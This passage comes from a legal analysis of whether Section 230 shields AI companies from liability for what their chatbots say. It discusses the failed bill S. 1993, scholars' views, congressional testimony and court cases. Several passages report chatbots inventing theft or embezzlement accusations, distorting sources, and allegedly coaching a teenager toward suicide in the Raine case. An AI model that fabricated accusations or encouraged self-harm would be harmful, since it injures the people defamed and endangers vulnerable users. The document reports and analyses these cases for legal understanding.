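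The argument about prompts works when the user supplies the libel, but not when someone asks "Who is John Smith?" and the chatbot replies that Smith is a thief. If the prompt made the user the author of that reply, the user would be responsible for an accusation they had never heard before. The argument about training data has a different weakness. All the words in the reply may have appeared online without anyone having made the accusation.

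Miers has since changed her mind about the text. Now a law professor at the University of Akron, she told Brown (2026), in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, that chatbots "don't merely 'remix' third-party content" but express their developers' editorial choices. That makes the developers at least partial creators, she argues, so Section 230 does not protect them. She would like a new immunity for generative AI, because she finds it hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately got around its reasonable precautions. That may be a good reason for Congress to act, but a court could not find such an immunity in the 1996 text, under which a company that helps create a libel counts as one of its creators even if it was careful.

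She still opposes a blanket exclusion like the one in S. 1993. At a panel that Hiroki summarized, she warned that such a rule could affect the ranking, sorting and editing of other people's content.

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has suggested that courts might treat the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators", a status with no clear precedent. Co-creation describes many chatbot conversations better than either side's account does. But it would not help the companies much, because the statute's definition allows several people to be responsible for one piece of content, and being responsible "in part" is enough to lose protection. A company would do better to argue that the user alone contributed the unlawful part.

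Bambauer and Surdeanu (2023) argued that Section 230 was likely to protect AI companies in many cases. Volokh cites their distinction between repackaging existing content and producing "new semantic content", and accepts that a company may be immune when its model accurately restates what it learned. In 2025 the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote that language models could materially contribute to unlawful speech, but only in narrow cases. These writers disagree with Volokh more about how often a chatbot produces new content than about the rule itself.

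Brown also considers whether the chatbot could be the "another" provider, which would make its company only a host. But the definition of a content provider refers to a "person or entity", and JD Supra's *Social Links* points out that software is neither. A business that runs another company's model has a more plausible argument. Henderson and his coauthors think that Hugging Face, which hosted a chatbot built on other developers' models, probably had immunity for that service even if the developers did not. A shop that put OpenAI's model on its website could make the same argument, unless its own instructions to the model had produced the false statement. S. 1993 would have ended this defense, because it covered the "use" of generative AI as well as its provision.

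### Four answers about a builder

Henderson and colleagues place AI systems on a spectrum from a search engine, which Section 230 is more likely to cover, to a "creative engine", which it is less likely to cover. A chatbot's position can change from one answer to the next. Suppose a builder sues a chatbot's maker over four different answers.

In the first, the chatbot quotes, word for word, a blogger's claim that the builder steals customers' deposits. The company should win on either side's reading, because the blogger wrote the accusation, the quotation adds nothing to it, and the search cases apply directly. But an exact quotation can still mislead. Henderson and his coauthors describe a system that answered a question about what to do during a seizure by quoting a medical website's list of things *not* to do. Every word came from the website, but the system left out the warning that these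 were things to avoid. A court could well find that this omission was a material contribution to the harm.

The second answer summarizes a newspaper article. According to the article, a customer accused the builder of theft and the police found no evidence, but the summary states that the builder stole the money. The company would argue that it was digesting someone else's content and that Google won in *O'Kroley* even though its excerpt gave a false impression. The builder would answer that Google had only shortened the page, whereas the chatbot wrote a new sentence with a meaning the article did not support. The builder has the better argument here, because the lawsuit is entirely about that mistake. A link to the newspaper might even make things worse, because it would make the false sentence look well sourced. The company would have the better argument if the article itself had wrongly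 called the builder a thief and the chatbot had paraphrased it accurately.

In the third, the chatbot invents a theft conviction that appears nowhere online. This is the clearest case against immunity, because the company's system supplied the accusation that makes the answer unlawful. Baughman (2026) adds in *Defamation by chatbot* that the separate protection for good-faith moderation wouldn't help either, since it assumes that a platform is moderating someone else's content.

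In the fourth example, an angry customer writes that the builder is a thief and asks the chatbot to make the complaint sound more professional. If the model only corrects the spelling and smooths the sentences, the customer is still the source of the libel, and the company has a good claim to immunity. The material contribution test concerns what makes a statement unlawful, and correcting the grammar does not make the accusation false. Opponents of coverage could still argue that the model wrote the final text and made it more believable. If the model added that the builder had "defrauded dozens of families", the company would be at least partly responsible for that claim, though it could still seek immunity for the customer's original one.

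A single page can contain both user posts and AI output. Lawfare gives the example of a user on X who asks Grok whether a war video in someone's post is real. X can invoke Section 230 for the post, but Grok's answer is new information, and X has a much weaker claim to protection for it.

### Would a clarifying bill imply that the immunity existed?

S. 1993 would have waived a defense that the company very likely has for the builder's first answer. For the third answer, it would mostly have clarified that the company has no such defense. The bill's title and its sponsors' description were therefore each partly accurate.

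Carson thinks the text already excludes AI output, but he wants Congress to say so before a court decides otherwise. He points to *Zeran*, the 1997 AOL decision. He calls that ruling reasonable given how little guidance the judges had, but says people have spent a generation arguing about its consequences. Baughman reads the law the same way but sees no need to rewrite it, because it never promised immunity for original content. Carson's worry about the courts would be reasonable even if the text were clear, since one influential appeals court could extend immunity to AI output, and years could pass before Congress or the Supreme Court responded.

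People have drawn opposite conclusions from the bill's existence about whether Section 230 covers AI output. When the bill came out, Axios wrote that it strengthened the argument against coverage. Henderson and his coauthors thought that introducing such a bill suggested "some possibility" that Section 230 did cover AI. *Generative AI Is the Next Challenge for Section 230* (2023), from the technology think tank ITIF, could support the reverse inference. It asked Congress to "expand" the law to protect AI-generated content, so presumably the law did not already cover it. These proposals show only that people in 2023 were unsure whether Section 230 applied.

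The bill's failure is almost no evidence of whether Section 230 covers AI output. The Supreme Court has repeatedly warned against reading much into failed bills, because Congress may decline to pass a bill for many reasons. Cruz, whose objection stopped S. 1993, did not say that AI companies had immunity under Section 230 or that they should keep it.

Passing the bill would have mattered more because, as Schatz worried, a new statute might imply that AI companies had been immune before it. Courts normally presume that an amendment changes the law, although they recognize that Congress sometimes amends a law only to clear up a doubt. Congress can make that purpose explicit, as it did in the 2018 sex-trafficking law, which stated that Section 230 was "never intended" to protect websites that unlawfully promote prostitution. S. 1993 had no such statement. A sentence saying that Section 230 had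 never protected a company for unlawful content its own AI helped create would have answered most of the companies' argument, while leaving them their defense for accurate quotations from before the bill.

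## What have AI companies argued, and what have courts decided?

In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive told Congress that the company was not claiming Section 230 protection. Two years later OpenAI listed Section 230 as a defense when the parents of a dead teenager sued the company. No American court seems to have ruled on whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own answers. In the best-known chatbot cases, courts have decided other questions. The closest ruling, from March 2026, concerned scam advertisements that Meta's AI had allegedly helped to write.

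### What the companies told Congress

At the May 2023 hearing, Dick Durbin said Sam Altman had agreed on a podcast that Section 230 doesn't apply to generative AI. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Altman replied that he didn't yet know the right answer and that a very new technology needed a new framework. He thought AI companies, their users and the businesses that build products on their models should bear responsibility.

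Lindsey Graham then asked whether OpenAI was claiming that Section 230 applied to ChatGPT. Altman replied, "I don't think Section 230 is even the right framework." Graham asked again, and Altman said, "No, I don't think we're saying anything like that." Altman was describing OpenAI's position at the time and the kind of law he wanted. He didn't say that Section 230, as written in 1996, excluded ChatGPT, or promise that OpenAI would never invoke the law.

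Graham asked the same question of the other company witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM. Without answering yes or no, she said that IBM was "not a platform company" and had long wanted Section 230's protection to depend on reasonable care. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, said nobody knew whether Section 230 applied. Hawley told him it would be easy for Congress to say that it didn't.

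The May hearing doesn't fit well with Hawley's later claim, printed in the Congressional Record (2023), that every company witness he asked that year had said no. Graham asked the question in May, and only Altman came close to saying no. Hawley may have been thinking of later hearings. In September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, praised the senators' framework for AI legislation, which included a statement that Section 230 does not apply to AI. But his opening remarks, in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-154*, dealt with licensing, safety and privacy and didn't mention Section 230, so his praise was hardly a concession on that point.

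Hawley also changed his position. In May he told Altman, "you're not protected by Section 230", and said the problem was that no federal law guaranteed people harmed by AI a right to sue. By December he was blaming Section 230. S. 1993 addressed Section 230 but not the lack of a guaranteed right to sue.

### OpenAI's answer in the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in the spring of 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and coached him toward suicide, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

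OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November. It called the death a tragedy but said the full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that, according to the company, the chatbot had directed Raine more than 100 times to seek help, and he had told it that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. NBC News reported that the filing listed Section 230 among the company's defenses.

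Hawley had suspected that the companies would change their position once someone sued, and in this case OpenAI did. But the filing is weaker evidence of OpenAI's view of the law than it might seem, because defendants usually list every defense they can think of in their first answer. They may lose any they leave out, and many of those they list never come up again. Altman's testimony doesn't bind the company in court, though the family's lawyers could make good use of it there.

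If OpenAI pursues a Section 230 defense, it will probably have to argue that Raine's prompts made him the source of ChatGPT's replies. That argument is hard to make about replies he didn't dictate.

A judge could also reject the defense without deciding who created those words. Section 230 applies only to claims that treat a company as a publisher or speaker, and the Raines' suit also attacks ChatGPT's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a driver's speed, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast. The court treated this as a complaint about a product rather than about anything Snapchat had published. If OpenAI wins on causation, the court won't need to rule on Section 230.

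### Cases fought on other grounds

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. When she sued, the app's maker, Character Technologies, argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. It did not raise Section 230. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida rejected the First Amendment argument for the time being and let most of Garcia's claims proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, which ended the case before an appeals court could consider it.

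The two defenses are hard to combine because a company that calls a chatbot's output its own protected speech will struggle to argue that the words came from somebody else. Character Technologies partly avoided this problem by relying on its users' right to receive speech, which doesn't depend on who the speaker is.

*Walters v. OpenAI* was closer to the kind of case people had in mind when they debated S. 1993. A journalist asked ChatGPT for a summary of a lawsuit, and the output falsely described the suit as accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued for defamation in Georgia. In May 2025 a state judge ruled for OpenAI before trial, entirely on defamation law. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT's output could be false and had soon worked out that the accusation was untrue, so the judge found that a reasonable reader in his position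 would not have taken it as fact. Walters also failed to show that OpenAI had been at fault or that the output had harmed him.

OpenAI won even though its chatbot had invented an accusation, which is the type of output that Section 230 is least likely to protect. But the facts were unusually favorable to the company, because only one person read the answer and he didn't believe it. Someone who lost a job over an accusation that a chatbot invented would have a much stronger claim.

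People have also sued Elon Musk's company xAI over sexualized images made with its chatbot Grok. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in New York in January 2026. xAI then sued her in Texas, saying she had broken terms of service that required her to sue there. xAI has separately challenged a Minnesota law, and its first count rests on the First Amendment. Unlike a Section 230 defense, that argument doesn't require the company to show that someone else made the picture.

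### Bouck v. Meta: when the AI writes the ad

The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* lost money on a Chinese penny stock in a "pump-and-dump" scheme, in which fraudsters talk up a cheap stock and sell their own shares once victims have pushed up the price. The victims first saw ads for investment groups on Facebook and Instagram. One appeared to show Kevin O'Leary, from the television show *Shark Tank*, promoting a group that shared stock tips. Another appeared to show Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America, offering free training with "95% accuracy" and daily returns of 30 to 40 percent.

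Their argument against Section 230 depended on three tools that Meta gives advertisers, which *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) describes in detail. Flexible Format chooses an ad's images, layout and placement. Dynamic Creative combines an advertiser's pictures, text and other components into different versions for different viewers. Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to change images and write new text. The complaint alleged that the scammers had used these tools at least to produce variations of the Subramanian ads.

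Meta replied that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied everything unlawful. Courts have often accepted this defense. In *Carafano v. Metrosplash* (2003), for instance, the Ninth Circuit protected a dating site after a stranger filled in its questionnaire to create a fake profile of an actress.

On 24 March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal trial court in San Francisco refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He relied partly on a test by a Reuters journalist, who had asked Advantage+ Creative for an ad asking people if they were interested in making 10 percent a week. The tool produced ads saying that and added lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?", followed by a promise of steady weekly income from a "proven system". The judge accepted that the tool would not have produced such language without the scammers' inspiration, but said "that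 language is still the creation of Meta".

Since the case was at an early stage, Seeborg had to assume the complaint was true. He found it plausible that Meta had created some of the false statements, but he did not find that it had written the particular ads that fooled these plaintiffs. He let them pursue claims for negligence, unjust enrichment, and aiding and abetting fraud, and dismissed their contract and discrimination claims.

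If other courts follow Seeborg's reasoning about what Meta knew, a chatbot's maker could be said to know whatever its users type. Under California law, a company aids a fraud only if it knows about it. Seeborg thought the ads were so absurd that a jury could infer Meta knew they were fraudulent once they had passed its review. When Meta pointed out that software did the reviewing, he called this response "confounding", because Meta had chosen to use software. He also thought Meta might have learned of the fraud earlier, when a scammer asked its AI for an ad with a celebrity, a secret chat room and enormous returns. Tushnet objected that Meta had no specific knowledge of the fraud, and that the ruling penalizes a company for reviewing ads automatically when it could have skipped review altogether. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's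 law blog, made a related criticism, that the judge had barely examined what it means for a machine to know something.

The plaintiffs' success lasted less than three months. On 11 June, Seeborg dismissed the case under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act, a 1998 law that blocks many state-law class actions over false statements connected with securities trades. Meta argued that the theory that had defeated its Section 230 defense now required dismissal, and the judge agreed. If Meta had helped create false statements that led people to buy stock, the case was really about securities fraud, and if the statements hadn't mattered to the purchases, the claims failed anyway. Another judge of the same court relied on this reasoning in July in two similar suits against Meta.

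The plaintiffs could in theory sue under federal securities law, but Goldman's blog doubted that they would, because they would have to plead so much. The Supreme Court has also held that private plaintiffs can't use the main federal securities fraud provision against someone who only aided a fraud. The 1998 law doesn't apply outside securities cases, though, so someone who bought a useless medicine because of an AI-written ad could use the March reasoning.

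### Where the courts have drawn the line

On the day of his first *Bouck* ruling, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, another case about ads for Chinese stock scams. The plaintiffs argued that Meta's algorithms had amplified ads that falsely showed them endorsing investments. The judge held that the scammers alone had chosen to use the plaintiffs' likenesses and invent the endorsements. Meta's tools had helped spread the fraud, but they treated all content alike, so Section 230 protected the company.

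The two outcomes show how much depends on what a plaintiff alleges. The ads came from similar schemes on the same platforms, but Meta lost its defense only where the complaint alleged that its AI had written some of them.

*Forrest v. Meta*, a 2024 decision that Seeborg relied on, falls in between. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, sued over scam ads that used his likeness. The judge accepted that Meta could contribute enough to an ad to lose Section 230 protection by improving its appearance to attract more attention. That reasoning is harder to defend than *Bouck*, because making a false ad more attractive doesn't make it false, whereas text an AI invents can add a new falsehood.

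### What Bouck means for chatbots

*Bouck* is a trial court's ruling on a complaint, so no other court has to follow it. Because Meta eventually won the case, it had little reason to appeal the part about Section 230.

The decision's logic would still hurt a chatbot maker sued over an invented accusation. Meta could at least point to scammers who wanted a fraudulent ad and had told the AI what to promise, but a chatbot maker has no such person to point to when someone asks an innocent question and gets a libel in reply. Goldman's blog suggested the decision could be read to mean that Section 230 doesn't cover new material from a model but may still cover words the model copies exactly from its sources or its user.

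The decision gives much less guidance on accurate summaries of other people's articles, and it is hard to apply to the suicide cases. A false promise of huge returns is unlawful because of its content, so a court can ask who wrote it. In Raine's case, the alleged harm built up over many conversations, and perhaps no single sentence was unlawful.

In a ruling that Techdirt covered in July 2026, the Regional Court of Munich in Germany ordered Google to stop making false claims about two publishers in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The AI had confused the publishers with disreputable companies and made connections that did not appear in any of the pages it linked to. The court held that the summaries were Google's own content. It applied German law, so the ruling does not bind American courts interpreting Section 230, but an American plaintiff could also argue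 that a summary is the company's own content if none of its sources support it.

### California v. Meta: a defense, but not a way out of court

On 10 August 2026, in *California v. Meta*, the Ninth Circuit made Section 230 less useful even to companies it clearly covers. The case arose from lawsuits accusing social media companies of designing products that harm children. A trial judge had refused to apply Section 230 to some of the claims, and Meta wanted the Ninth Circuit to review that decision immediately.

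Federal courts normally don't let a party appeal a ruling until the case is over. They make an exception for some rights that a trial would destroy, such as certain officials' right not to stand trial. To appeal early, Meta therefore had to show that Section 230 makes it immune from being sued. The three-judge panel held that Section 230 is only a defense against liability, which Meta can still raise on appeal if it loses the case.

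Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argued that the panel had disregarded many of the court's own earlier decisions and weakened the law's main benefit, early dismissal of lawsuits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026) warned that the ruling would hurt small services as well as big ones.

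Companies can still ask a trial judge to dismiss a case under Section 230, and the judge can agree, as Seeborg did in *Suddeth*. Under the ruling, if the judge refuses, the company may have to hand over internal documents, question witnesses and go through a trial before an appeals court considers whether it should have won at the start. Many companies would settle first. Another federal appeals court had already reached the same conclusion in *General Steel v. Chumley* (2016), but the Ninth Circuit covers California, where OpenAI, Google and Meta are based. The Raines, however, sued in a California state court, which follows its own rules on appeals.

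The ruling is a bigger problem for AI companies because it is unclear whether Section 230 covers them. A judge who is unsure whether a chatbot's answer counts as someone else's information may well let the case continue, and the company can't count on a quick appeal. The ruling could also delay an answer on whether Section 230 covers chatbots. If a judge dismisses an entire case under Section 230, the plaintiff can appeal at once, but a company that loses the argument usually has to wait. The first appeals court to decide the question may therefore do so in a case that the company won in the lower court.
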